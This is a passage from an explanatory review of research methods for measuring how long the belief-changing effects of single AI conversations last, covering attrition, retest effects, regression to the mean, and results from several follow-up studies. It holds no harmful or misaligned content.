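A real persuasive conversation could easily make some people more likely to return and others less likely, since it may please supporters and irritate opponents. Lee bounds assume that the effect on returning goes in the same direction for everyone. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, notes that it is sometimes unclear whether this assumption holds, and proposes a weaker version. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) lets the direction differ between people with different measured characteristics, and still gets a very narrow range for Job Corps. In a persuasion study, baseline belief is the obvious characteristic to use.

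In the Kirk follow-up, 85.7% of the debunking group and 81.6% of the control group returned, so Costello and colleagues trimmed 4.7% of the returners in the debunking group. After trimming, the estimated effect on general conspiracy beliefs was between −5.7 and −1.1 points. If the assumption behind the trimming holds, selective return alone can't explain the result. But with sampling error included, the range widened to between −9.7 and 3.0 points, so selective return and chance together could explain it.

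The same experiment gives some reason to doubt the assumption. About 2.8% of believers in the debunking group quit during the first session, compared with 0.4% of those who read the list of facts. Some of those who quit the debunking would probably have returned a month later if they had read the list instead. The debunking seems to have made a few people less likely to return and others more likely.

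### Filling in the baseline

The simplest remedy is to use each missing participant's baseline rating as their follow-up rating. This keeps the whole sample in the analysis and assumes that any effect on the missing participants has disappeared completely.

If 70% of each group returns and the effect among them is 3 points, using baseline scores for the missing participants gives an effect of 2.1 points, because the other 30% count as unchanged. With an immediate effect of 10 points, retention (the share of that effect that remains at follow-up) falls from 0.3 to 0.21. Researchers often treat this as a cautious estimate, which is usually right in a case like this.

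Replacing missing follow-up ratings with participants' ratings from before the conversation can overstate the effect when return rates differ between groups and beliefs are changing for other reasons. Suppose a conversation has no effect, but a news story raises everyone's belief by 10 points over the month. If 80% of the treated group and 70% of the control group return, their averages appear to rise by 8 and 7 points, and the study finds a 1-point effect that isn't real. The method can also overstate the effect if the people who left had reacted against the AI and now hold the opposite view more strongly. It also treats the filled-in ratings as if they were known exactly, so the confidence interval may be too narrow.

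Costello and colleagues set the immediate rating equal to the baseline for people who quit during the first session. They could not use this method to compare the groups at follow-up, because they had not asked for a baseline rating of the new beliefs. They did use a version of it for the persistence coefficient, which fell from 0.19 to 0.18 for general conspiracy beliefs.

Reporting the unadjusted effect alongside the results of all three remedies shows readers how much the conclusion depends on the missing participants. If the results agree, the conclusion doesn't depend on a single assumption, though the results could still all be wrong in the same way.

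### Getting more people to return

Return rates vary widely, and not simply with the length of the delay:

| Study | Delay | Share who returned |
|---|---|---|
| Broockman and Kalla | 3 days to 3 months | about 80% each time |
| Coppock and colleagues | 30 days | 69% |
| Costello and colleagues, Kirk | about 1 month | 84% |
| Lin and colleagues | 41 days on average | 84% |
| Costello and colleagues, Trump | about 2 months | 57% |
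| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5 to 10 months | 69% |

The studies don't all count from the same starting point, so small differences mean little. Still, more people returned after a median of ten months in the 2026 experiments than after two months in the Trump experiment. Both experiments by Costello and colleagues recruited through CloudResearch. The gap may exist because the researchers invited the Kirk participants back but opened the later Trump survey to a wider pool that included the earlier participants.

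The choice of panel affects who can return and what researchers learn about those who don't. A suitable panel gives each person a lasting ID and lets researchers invite specific people back months later. Some survey companies hand over only completed responses, and Lo and colleagues advise negotiating in advance for at least basic information about people who started but didn't finish.

Researchers should ask for consent to recontact before they assign anyone to a conversation. If they ask afterwards, people who disliked the AI may refuse, and the conversation will have influenced who can be invited. If they also say at the start when the follow-up will happen and what it pays, people who don't want to do it can leave before assignment, when their departure can't make the groups differ.

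Quitting a study is much easier online than in a laboratory, so Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser (2010) propose in *The Online Laboratory* that all participants start with the same task, which gets them to invest effort before the groups receive different treatments. In an AI study, participants could explain their view in writing and exchange a few messages with a neutral chatbot. This would also reveal broken microphones and chat windows before assignment. However, the results would then apply only to people willing to do the opening task.

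Studies often pay participants to keep them from dropping out, and Lo and colleagues cite some evidence for making payment conditional on finishing. At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid, a five-minute follow-up costs £1 per person. Doubling the fee for 1,000 people would add £1,000 before platform charges, which is little compared with the cost of running a new set of conversations. The fee and the number and timing of reminders should be the same in every group. A neutral invitation is safer, because one that mentions the AI or the topic could attract the people who enjoyed the conversation.

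Short follow-ups take less effort to complete, and if the belief questions come first, participants who quit halfway will still have supplied the outcome. Researchers should keep the baseline questions in the first session, even though dropping them would save time. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* found that a baseline measurement can still improve precision after a substantial loss of participants. Researchers also need the baseline answers to check whether the people who return differ from those who don't.

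None of these measures guarantees a high return rate, so researchers may want to reserve part of the budget for people who don't respond. Lo and colleagues describe double sampling, in which researchers pick some of the non-returners at random and try much harder to reach them, for instance with a larger payment. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people in each group don't return. The researchers pick 60 of the 300 at random, offer them several times the usual fee, and hear from 50. Because the 60 were picked at random, their answers can represent all 300, except for the share who wouldn't reply even to the larger offer.

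The 10 of the 60 who didn't reply represent 50 of the 300, or 5% of the whole group. With 30% missing from each group, worst-case bounds on a 100-point scale would be 60 points wide. Pursuing 60 people per group leaves only 5% unaccounted for and narrows the bounds to 10 points. That is still too wide to measure a small lasting effect, but the 50 answers also show directly whether people who ignored the first invitation differ from those who accepted it.

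## What asking the same people twice does to their answers

Participants who return for a follow-up have usually answered the same question twice already, once before the conversation and once right after it. If having answered before changes their later answers, researchers call the change a retest effect.

Many retest effects don't bias the results of a randomised experiment, because they shift both groups equally. Earlier questions cause bias when they affect the two groups differently. For example, a treated person who rates a congestion charge straight after the conversation reviews the arguments they have just read, while a control participant who has been chatting about cats has no such arguments to review. Comparing the two groups can't remove this effect, because only the treated group experiences it.

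### How earlier questions change later answers

People may remember an earlier answer and repeat it, which can make the lasting change look larger or smaller than it is. But they often don't notice that their answers have changed. Jordan and colleagues mention an experiment with 965 students in which many of those who gave a different answer the second time said their opinion had stayed the same.

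A question can also make people more attentive to a topic. Someone who has just rated a congestion charge may, over the following month, read news stories about it that they would otherwise have skipped. The difference between the groups shrinks if control participants come across the AI's arguments this way, and grows if treated participants mostly notice stories that fit their new view.

Repeating the question also makes the study's purpose easier to guess, though Mummolo and Peterson's results suggest that this matters little. The testing effect is more worrying, because recalling something strengthens the memory of it, often more than studying it again does. In 2006 the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read short passages, then either reread them or write down what they could remember. Five minutes later, the students who had reread the passages recalled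 slightly more than the others (81% against 75%), but a week later they recalled less (42% against 56%). A test can therefore slow forgetting without giving people any new information.

### When testing keeps an effect alive

*Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments with Bad News, an online game that teaches players to recognise misinformation techniques by having them use the techniques. In the first two, a control group played Tetris instead. Participants rated the reliability of news headlines before and right after playing. The first experiment then tested its participants three more times over about three months. The second tested its participants only once more, after two months.

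Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020), in *Supplemental Materials for Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, list the average ratings at every test. The effects below, calculated from those averages, are how much further trust in misleading headlines fell among Bad News players than among Tetris players, compared with baseline:

| | Experiment 1: regular tests | Experiment 2: no tests in between |
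|---|---|---|
| People who completed it | 118 | 110 |
| Effect right after the game | 0.53 points | 0.42 points |
| Effect at the last test | 0.53 points after three months | 0.15 points after two months |
| Retention ratio | 1.0 | 0.36 |

In the first experiment the effect even rose slightly at the tests in between, to 0.57 and then 0.65.

The third experiment found no sign that participants kept up their scores by memorising their answers to particular headlines. At a later test, 87 players who had not seen the misleading headlines before gave them an average rating of 2.79. Seventy players from the first experiment, who already knew those headlines, gave them an average of 2.63, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

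The comparison between the first two experiments is suggestive at best. The regular tests were not randomly assigned, and the experiments differed in their participants and delays. Only 57% of participants completed the second experiment, compared with 78% in the first. The second was also small. Its effect shrank by 0.27 points, but the published averages imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.02 to 0.56 for that decline. Because everyone in both experiments took a test right after the game, the comparison cannot show whether that first test affected later answers.

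In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) examined how taking a test right after an intervention affects later results. In a study of 503 people, some judged a set of social media posts right after watching an inoculation video. Two days later, they were still better than the control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones, by 0.42 standard deviations. People who took their first test two days after the video did no better than the control group (a difference of 0.01). In a second study, with 673 people and a game instead of a video, the researchers found similar results and linked the benefit to better memory of the lessons. Maertens and colleagues later listed quizzing people among the booster sessions that work.

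Asking people to rate a belief right after a conversation may prolong the effect being measured. Suppose a conversation raises belief by 10 points, of which 2 would normally remain after a month. If the immediate rating helps people remember the belief, 3 points might remain instead. The retention ratio would then be 0.3 in the study but 0.2 for ordinary users, who don't fill in a questionnaire after a chat.

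Rating a belief probably affects people's later answers less than the tests in the inoculation studies did. Judging a series of posts gives people practice at the skill they have just learned, whereas moving a slider takes a few seconds and doesn't require recalling any arguments. But some AI experiments ask for more than a rating. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people whose belief had fallen to explain what they had found persuasive, and asked everyone else why the AI had not persuaded them. In a study with a follow-up, writing those explanations could help the persuasion last in people who had changed their minds and make the others more resistant.

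### What a baseline rating does

A baseline rating comes before the conversation, so it can't strengthen anyone's memory of what the AI said. Consistent with this, Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues found no sign that taking a test before playing the same game changed the results, in two studies with 2,159 people in total (*Disentangling Item and Testing Effects in Inoculation Research on Online Misinformation*, 2021).

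Many political scientists used to avoid baseline questions for fear that people would stick to their first answer. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs with and without repeated questions in six studies. The designs tended to give the same results, and repeating questions made the estimates much more precise. However, Jordan and colleagues' larger replication, with 13,163 people, found that effects were on average 20% smaller when people answered twice (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). Individual results varied widely. In one sample, information about how little the United States spends on foreign aid had a 39% smaller effect on support for it when people answered twice, while another experiment's effect was 77% larger.

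If people were copying answers they remembered, putting more questions between the two ratings should have made the effects larger. Instead, effects were if anything slightly weaker when the ratings were further apart. But both ratings were always in the same survey, so this doesn't show what happens over a month.

A 20% bias can still be worth accepting, because asking for a baseline typically halved the standard error. Let *E* be the true effect and *SE* the standard error without a baseline. The average squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its squared standard error, so including the baseline gives a more accurate estimate when

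$$(0.2E)^2 + (0.5\,SE)^2 < SE^2$$

which is true whenever the effect is less than about 4.3 standard errors. Jordan and colleagues likewise recommend baselines for most research.

A conversation with an AI can have a much larger immediate effect than that. If the effect is 10 points and the standard error without a baseline is 1, the typical error is about 2 points with a baseline and 1 point without. At follow-up, the baseline is useful again. If 3 points remain and the standard error without a baseline is 1.5, adding a baseline lowers the typical error from 1.5 to about 1.2, even if it reduces the standard error by only 30%.

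The bias could also distort the retention ratio. If asking a baseline question shrinks the immediate and later effects by the same proportion, the ratio stays the same. But if people have forgotten their baseline answer by the follow-up, only the immediate effect shrinks. A true fall from 10 points to 3 would look like a fall from 8 to 3, and retention would appear to be 0.38 instead of 0.3.

What people do just before giving the baseline rating may also affect it. In the usual version of Costello and colleagues' experiment, participants describe a conspiracy theory and explain their evidence for it before rating their belief. Explaining a belief can expose gaps in one's understanding or make the belief feel better supported, and either would alter the baseline against which the researchers measure change.

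Costello and colleagues had 137 people rate their belief before setting out their evidence for it, instead of after. Their average baseline was 82.5, compared with 80.5 in the usual order, and their belief fell by 10.3 points instead of 10.9. Both differences could be due to chance, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect. Everyone also completed both steps before talking to the AI, so the experiment tested only their order and can't show what would happen without them.

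### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean, which occurs when researchers select people by a rating that contains some random error, can look like a retest effect. But it would happen even if participants had forgotten the first question.

Suppose the average rating among everyone screened is *m*, the people selected average *x*, and the two ratings have a correlation of *r*. If the overall average and spread of ratings stay the same, the selected group's expected second rating is

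$$m + r\,(x - m)$$

Suppose researchers screen a population with an average belief of 50 and select believers who average 80. If ratings a few minutes apart correlate at 0.9, the believers will average 77 the second time. If ratings a month apart correlate at 0.7, they will average 71, an apparent fall of 9 points even though nobody has tried to change their belief.

A control group corrects for regression to the mean if researchers select participants before randomly assigning them, because both groups then regress equally. If the treated group's average falls from 80 to 66 after a month and the control group averages 71, the persuasive effect is 5 points, not the 14 that a before-and-after comparison would suggest.

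Even in a randomized experiment, choosing whom to follow up by their immediate rating can make persuasion seem to fade when it hasn't. Suppose researchers follow up only the treated participants whose rating fell by at least 20 points during the conversation. Some of those people set the slider too low by accident, and at follow-up they will answer closer to their true belief. The group's average rating will then rise even if every real change has lasted. The follow-up should include everyone, whether or not the conversation seemed to affect them.

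Researchers who need to select strong believers can reduce regression to the mean by screening people with one rating and taking a new baseline rating on another day. Most of the regression then happens between the two ratings, before the experiment starts.

### Leaving questions out at random

Researchers can measure a retest effect directly by leaving out a question for a random subset of participants. The standard version is the four-group design that the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed in 1949. Two groups rate their belief before and after a conversation, which is persuasive for one group and unrelated for the other. The other two groups have the same conversations but rate their belief only afterward. If the persuasive effect differs between the two pairs by more than chance would produce, answering the baseline question has influenced it.

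A study with a delayed follow-up has two earlier ratings that could matter, so it needs eight groups. Each row below stands for two of them, one with the persuasive conversation and one with the unrelated one. The effects are invented:

| Baseline (t0) | Immediate rating (t1) | Follow-up rating (t2) | Persuasive effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 3.0 |
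| No | Yes | Yes | 4.2 |
| No | No | Yes | 3.2 |

Here, asking for an immediate rating raises the lasting effect by 1 point, and asking for a baseline rating lowers it by 0.2 points. The last row is closest to ordinary use because nobody in that group rated the belief before the follow-up.

Such comparisons can require very large samples. If the lasting effect disappears without an immediate rating, as in the study by Capewell and colleagues, detecting that difference takes about twice as many people per group as detecting the lasting effect itself. If the immediate rating accounts for only a third of the effect, detecting the difference takes 18 times as many.

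When researchers can't run all eight groups, the best compromise is probably to give everyone the baseline and leave out the immediate rating for a random half, as in the first two rows. There is fairly good evidence that baselines are mostly harmless, and they make the estimate at follow-up more precise. The immediate effect is usually large enough to measure in half the sample. But in the half without the immediate rating, researchers can no longer check whether the people who returned had been persuaded more than those who didn't.

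### Changing the question and its setting

A different wording makes it harder to repeat an old answer. Researchers who first ask whether the city should charge cars for entering the centre could later ask whether driving there should stay free, and reverse the scale. But people may answer a new wording differently even when their views haven't changed. When Maertens and colleagues introduced new headlines in their third experiment, the average rating of misleading headlines barely changed, but the rating for headlines using emotional language rose by 0.74 points and the rating for those impersonating a source fell by 0.59. Researchers who tested only one of these categories could have mistaken the change of headlines for decay or growing resistance.

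Researchers can avoid this by assigning wordings at random. Half of each group answers version A first and version B at follow-up, and the other half does the reverse. Each version then appears equally often at both times. Roozenbeek and colleagues found that the choice of headlines had some influence on the game's measured effect, so reporting results for each version separately is also useful.

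People are less likely to think back to the conversation before they answer if the follow-up is presented as a separate survey. The invitation can describe a general survey on current affairs, and the belief question can sit among questions on other subjects. Researchers should ask participants at the start for permission to contact them about further studies, and tell them about the connection once they have finished. The disguise is weaker on panels that show the researcher's name, since people may recognise it.

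### What to measure later

Researchers can measure how much of the original change remains only by repeating the original question or using a version known to be equivalent. But memory of earlier answers is most likely to affect responses to that question, so it helps to measure other outcomes too.

After a conversation about congestion charges, researchers could ask for views on related topics that participants haven't rated before, such as parking fees or bus lanes. A lasting effect on these views would be hard to explain as participants repeating old answers. But finding no effect could mean either that the original change faded or that it never spread to other beliefs. The estimate is also less precise without a baseline.

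To see whether people still use the AI's arguments at follow-up, researchers can ask them to explain their view, then count how many of the conversation's arguments appear, without knowing which group each person was in. Everyone should answer the same question, and only after rating their belief, so that writing the explanation can't influence the rating. Costello and colleagues used a language model to look for 15 features in participants' explanations, such as praise for the AI's facts or complaints of bias. The question they asked depended on whether a person's belief had fallen, so it is hard to interpret differences between the answers of people who changed and people who didn't.

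A single scale can mix up what people believe with how confident they are. On Costello and colleagues' scale, 0 meant "definitely false", 50 "uncertain" and 100 "definitely true". Somebody at 50 might have weighed the evidence and found it balanced, or might have no idea. In the second experiment, the AI's debunking clearly lowered average belief, but only 23% of the people who started above 50 ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the control group. Most people became less sure of a theory without coming to think it false. A follow-up could report the share who crossed the midpoint alongside the average, and separately ask people how certain they are of their answer. A doubtful believer may be easier to convince again than someone who has firmly rejected the theory, even if the average rating looks stable for a while.

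Behaviour is the outcome least likely to be influenced by people's memory of where they set a slider, but it can differ from a rating even without a delay. Inoculation clearly helps people spot manipulative language when a researcher asks them to look for it. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, point out that this doesn't necessarily help people who are scrolling unprompted. To measure the effects of an AI conversation, researchers could record which articles people choose to read a month later, or whether they donate to a cause. These choices also depend on money, habit and opportunity, so the conversation's effects on them may be small.

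Researchers should also decide which questions to leave out of a follow-up. Costello and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that debunking had worked better on people who described themselves as open to evidence, but they had answered those questions about 12 days after the conversation. Being persuaded might have made them see themselves as more open-minded. The treated and control groups had similar scores, which makes this less likely, but asking before the conversation would have ruled it out.

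## What follow-ups of single AI conversations have found

By late 2026, researchers had followed up on single AI conversations ten days to ten months later. Their estimates of how much of the effect on belief remained range from about 14% to all of it.

### Conspiracy theories after two months

The first prominent study found one of the most durable effects. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* in *Science*. In their study, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory talked with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to debunk it. Nieman Lab reported that the conversations lowered belief by 20% on average, and the researchers wrote that this effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months".

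In the experiment described in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Talking to AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs*, participants named a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their evidence for it. Over three rounds of messages, the AI either challenged the theory or, in the control group, discussed something unrelated. The debunking conversations also lowered belief in conspiracy theories that participants had not named, so participants seem to have done more than concede a point about one statement.

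"Undiminished" means that the researchers detected no decay. Researchers also detected none in the intellectual humility experiment, where half of the effect could have disappeared unnoticed, but Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited more than five times as many people, so they were better able to detect a loss of that size. Their result still stands out because newspaper opinion pieces lost about half of their effect within ten days, and researchers could no longer detect the effect of COVID-19 fact-checks by the next survey.

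### Policy attitudes after one month

Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that less than half of the effect on attitudes to British policies remained after a month. Their first experiment, with 29,560 participants, included two conversations. The first was about one of ten issues, which the researchers chose partly because public support for them was moderate. The second drew on a set of several hundred issues. Instead of having the first conversation, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message that GPT-4o wrote.

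These are the effects in points on the 0 to 100 scale, measured in the same people both times:

| | Right after | One month later (95% confidence interval) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o conversation, ten issues | 8.8 | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.2) | 36% |
| GPT-4o conversation, hundreds of issues | 9.0 | 3.8 (2.9 to 4.6) | 42% |
| Written message, ten issues | 6.1 | 3.0 (1.5 to 4.5) | 50% |

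The paper's main text emphasises that conversation is much more persuasive than a written message. The difference was nearly 3 points right after the session and 0.2 points a month later. The researchers compared the two formats directly and estimated that the difference shrank by 2.8 points (0.5 to 5.2). The one-month estimates are too imprecise to show that the two formats had become equally persuasive, but most of the added effect of conversation seems to have been short-lived.

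Perhaps people kept some information from both formats, while the conversation also left them with fresh arguments in mind and a wish to be agreeable to whoever they had been talking to. The experiment wasn't designed to test that explanation.

### Policy attitudes after five to ten months

The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy positions, had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, and rated the position again. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the top performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human.

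The AIs were six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Immediately afterwards, the AIs had changed people's views more than any group of human persuaders had, including debaters who had spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying its replies. The AI lost its advantage over those debaters only when the researchers limited the length and speed of its messages to human levels.

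In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back. Of the 4,055 people in the first three experiments, 2,782 (69%) rated their attitudes again. The median delay was ten months for the first two experiments and five for the third.

| | Right after | Follow-up (95% confidence interval) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |
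| AI's advantage over humans | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) | 27% |

The AI's lasting effect is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the AI still had an advantage over humans, partly because the control group was small. The first two experiments had 6,489 conversations with an unrestricted AI but only 1,547 control conversations, so uncertainty about the control group's average limits how precisely the AI's effect can be estimated. Assigning more people to the control group at the start would have been better for a long follow-up.

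Repeat participation may also have biased the comparison. Each session within an experiment covered a different issue, but people could meet the same issue again in a later experiment. Someone in the control group for an issue might therefore have heard an AI argue about it a few months later. If this happened often, the control group's follow-up ratings would reflect some persuasion, and the true lasting effect would be larger than 1.9 points.

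The researchers preregistered all four experiments, but not the follow-up. For the follow-up, they reused the preregistered statistical models with the later rating in place of the immediate one, which left them less room to pick a favourable analysis. The AI's advantage over humans remained after they reweighted for dropout and calculated bounds. But the interval starts at 0.4, close enough to zero that a few different decisions about whom to include could make it include zero. A preregistered replication would therefore be more useful for this result than for the immediate effects, which are far from zero.

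#### What the researchers infer

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to reconcile with people answering inattentively or saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This argument is persuasive for the 1.9 points that remained. Careless answers add noise to both groups but don't push the AI group toward the AI's position. A participant who wanted to please the researchers ten months later would have to remember which side the AI had taken.

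The argument doesn't reach the other 11 points, which could still have been politeness as well as sincere changes of mind that wore off.

The researchers also consider how carefully people thought about what they read. An AI's long, rapid messages may leave less opportunity to argue back than a human's short, slow ones, and according to the elaboration likelihood model, attitudes formed with less thought fade faster. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans'. The researchers saw no sign of this, but the confidence intervals for the two retention ratios overlap so widely that the data can't rule it out.

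#### Donations

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, everyone who returned received a new £1 bonus and decided again how much to give. Neither effect was detectable in these later donations.

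The AI's advantage over the canvassers in donations fell from 14.7 pence immediately afterwards to 1.4 pence at follow-up, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. If it had lasted as well as the advantage on attitudes, of which 27% remained, it would have been 4 pence, which is inside the interval. The results therefore don't show that effects on behaviour fade faster than effects on attitudes.

The second decision also differed from the first because some people had already given to the charity. Some of them may have felt that they had done their share, while others may have formed a habit of giving. The experiment measured the combined effect of these reactions and any remaining persuasion.

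### Myths about psychology

Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, adapted the conspiracy experiments to myths about psychology, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. Their 375 participants rated 16 of these myths from 0 to 100, and the researchers selected the one each person believed most strongly. One group then discussed that myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against it over three rounds. A second group read a textbook-style passage of similar length about their myth, and a control group chatted with the AI about something unrelated. All three groups rated the myths again immediately afterward, after 10 days and after 2 months.

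The analysis of lasting effects used only the 311 people who answered every survey. These are their average ratings of the myth they had believed most:

| | Before | Right after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Unrelated AI chat | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

The first row shows that belief fell by 38.9 points and was still 34.1 points down after two months, so 88% of the change remained. But the control group's belief also fell by 13.7 points over those two months, although nobody had argued with them. Subtracting the control group's change at each survey gives an effect of 35.1 points right after the conversation, 29.4 points after 10 days (84% of the initial effect) and 20.3 points after two months (58%). The researchers' confidence interval for the two-month effect is about 10 to 30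 points, or roughly 30% to 85% of the initial effect.

The control group's drift is about what regression to the mean would produce when researchers pick the highest of 16 ratings. The group's average across all 16 myths was about 47, and in a pilot, ratings of the same myth ten days apart had a correlation of 0.73. Given these figures, regression to the mean predicts an average of 78 at the ten-day survey, and the actual average was 77.7. This check is rough because it pools 16 quite different myths, but it suggests that the drift needs no further explanation, at least up to the ten-day survey.

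Corbett and Tangen conclude that the AI tutor's advantage over the textbook passage diminished, and that the two had converged by two months. Their evidence is that the difference was no longer statistically significant, but it had only fallen from 9.8 points right after the session (3.0 to 16.5) to 8.1 points at two months (−1.1 to 17.3). The estimate also became less certain, partly because fewer people were left in the analysis. The tutor may have kept its whole advantage, unlike GPT-4o in the policy experiment, where the advantage of conversation over a written message nearly vanished in half the time.

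By two months, 20% of the control group had dropped out, compared with 11% of the AI tutor group and 8% of the textbook group, so leaving out everyone with a missing survey could have biased the result. The researchers checked that people who left had started with similar beliefs to those who stayed, but they pooled the three groups, which could hide opposite patterns in different groups. The ratings taken right after the tutor conversation are more reassuring. Belief averaged 50.7 among everyone who talked to the tutor and 52.3 among those who went on to answer every survey, so the people who stayed were not the ones the tutor had persuaded most.

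Unlike the effect of the conspiracy conversations, the effect of the tutoring did not extend to other beliefs, and belief in the other 15 myths fell no more than it did in the control group. Corbett and Tangen had anticipated this possibility, reasoning that conspiracy theories support one another while myths about psychology are mostly separate errors.

### Humility, morality and confidence

Several studies have followed people for two or three weeks. Two of them measured something broader than belief in a particular claim.

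In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, GPT-4.1 led participants through a twelve-minute conversation about intellectual humility. They first explained the concept in their own words, then applied it to given situations, and finally came up with their own examples. Of the 400 participants, 346 completed all the surveys. The effect on intellectual humility was the same after 14 days as right after the conversation.

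The researchers had told the AI to teach people to recognise the limits of their knowledge, be open to opposing views and revise their beliefs when the evidence is strong. The questionnaire then asked participants how well statements about these same habits described them. Someone who has just spent twelve minutes explaining why such habits are good may claim more of them without having changed, and may well do so again two weeks later. The researchers accept that they have shown only a change in questionnaire answers, and say that nobody yet has a good behavioural test of the trait.

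Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, set up one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules that nobody may break and another to reason from whatever would produce the best overall outcome. Participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the AIs and judged each again, and two weeks after that they judged them alone once more. In only half of the dilemmas would a harmful act do more good than harm. By comparing each person's answers to the two kinds of dilemma, the researchers calculated separate scores for that person's reluctance to do harm and concern with outcomes.

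Of the 160 people recruited, 34 did not finish, and the analysis covers 124. After the conversations, the groups' average scores for reluctance to do harm differed by 0.90. Two weeks later they differed by 0.52, so 58% of the gap remained. For concern with outcomes, the gap shrank from 0.94 to 0.77, so 82% of it remained.

The researchers conclude that durability depends on the kind of moral principle, because the first group's shift had weakened significantly and the second group's had not. But the two shifts had weakened by similar amounts, 0.23 and 0.16, and a sample of 124 is too small to distinguish them. The effects might also have lasted simply because the follow-up reused the dilemmas that participants had discussed with the AI, so they could repeat a verdict they remembered without having adopted any general principle. The follow-up experiment had no neutral group, so it shows how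 far the two AIs drove people apart but not how much each one contributed.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether GPT-4 could make people more or less sure of their own political views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The preregistered experiment had 1,968 participants, including a control group that had a non-political conversation. GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in their views, but there was no evidence that it could raise it. At least some of the loss persisted for up to 21 days, which is a weaker finding than a retention ratio near 1.

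### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, tested debunking on beliefs deeply rooted in religious and political identity. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the research and published the report. The participants were 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against the belief with one group and discussed the pros and cons of working from home with another. A third group only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no counterarguments.

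The debunking lowered belief by 16%. According to Ynet's *Brief chat with AI significantly reduces belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, about half of that reduction remained after a month. The Jerusalem Post adds that people who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews became 25% more favourable, and that this change also partly lasted. Neither news report explains how the researchers calculated the remaining half. Costello and Rabb, who both worked on this study, relied partly on the persistence coefficient in their follow-ups to the Trump and Kirk experiments, and if they did so here too, the 50% figure is not a retention ratio.

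### The results together

In this table, the share remaining is the later effect divided by the immediate effect, where the published figures allow that calculation. Effects are in points on a 0 to 100 scale unless the table gives another unit.

| Study and outcome | Participants and AI | Comparison group | Delay | Returned | Immediate effect | Later effect | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
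| Costello, Pennycook and Rand: conspiracy theories | 2,190, GPT-4 Turbo | Unrelated AI chat | 2 months | – | Belief down 20% | No decay detected | About 100% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: policy attitudes | 29,560 in the whole experiment, GPT-4o | No persuasive conversation | 1 month | – | 8.8 and 9.0 | 3.2 and 3.8 | 36% and 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: policy attitudes | 4,055, six models | Unrelated AI chat | 5 to 10 months | 69% | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
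| The same: donations | 2,888, Claude Opus 4.6 | Non-political chat | 4.5 months | – | 21 pence | None detected | – |
| Corbett and Tangen: psychology myths | 375, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Unrelated AI chat | 10 days, 2 months | 96%, 87% | 35.1 | 29.4, 20.3 | 84%, 58% |
| Intellectual humility | 400, GPT-4.1 | Unrelated AI chat | 14 days | 87% | 0.19 on a 7-point scale | 0.19 | About 100% |
| Lyu and colleagues: moral judgement | 160, GPT-4o | AI with the opposite principles | 2 weeks | 79% | Gaps of 0.90 and 0.94 | 0.52 and 0.77 | 58% and 82% |
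| Confidence in political views | 1,968, GPT-4 | Non-political chat | Up to 21 days | – | Lower confidence | Still lower | – |
| Rabb and colleagues: antisemitic conspiracy theories | 1,224, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Unrelated AI chat, or a bare warning | 1 month | – | Belief down 16% | – | About 50% |

The American election experiment by Lin and colleagues is missing because its well-known figure of one third is a persistence coefficient.

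### Why the results differ

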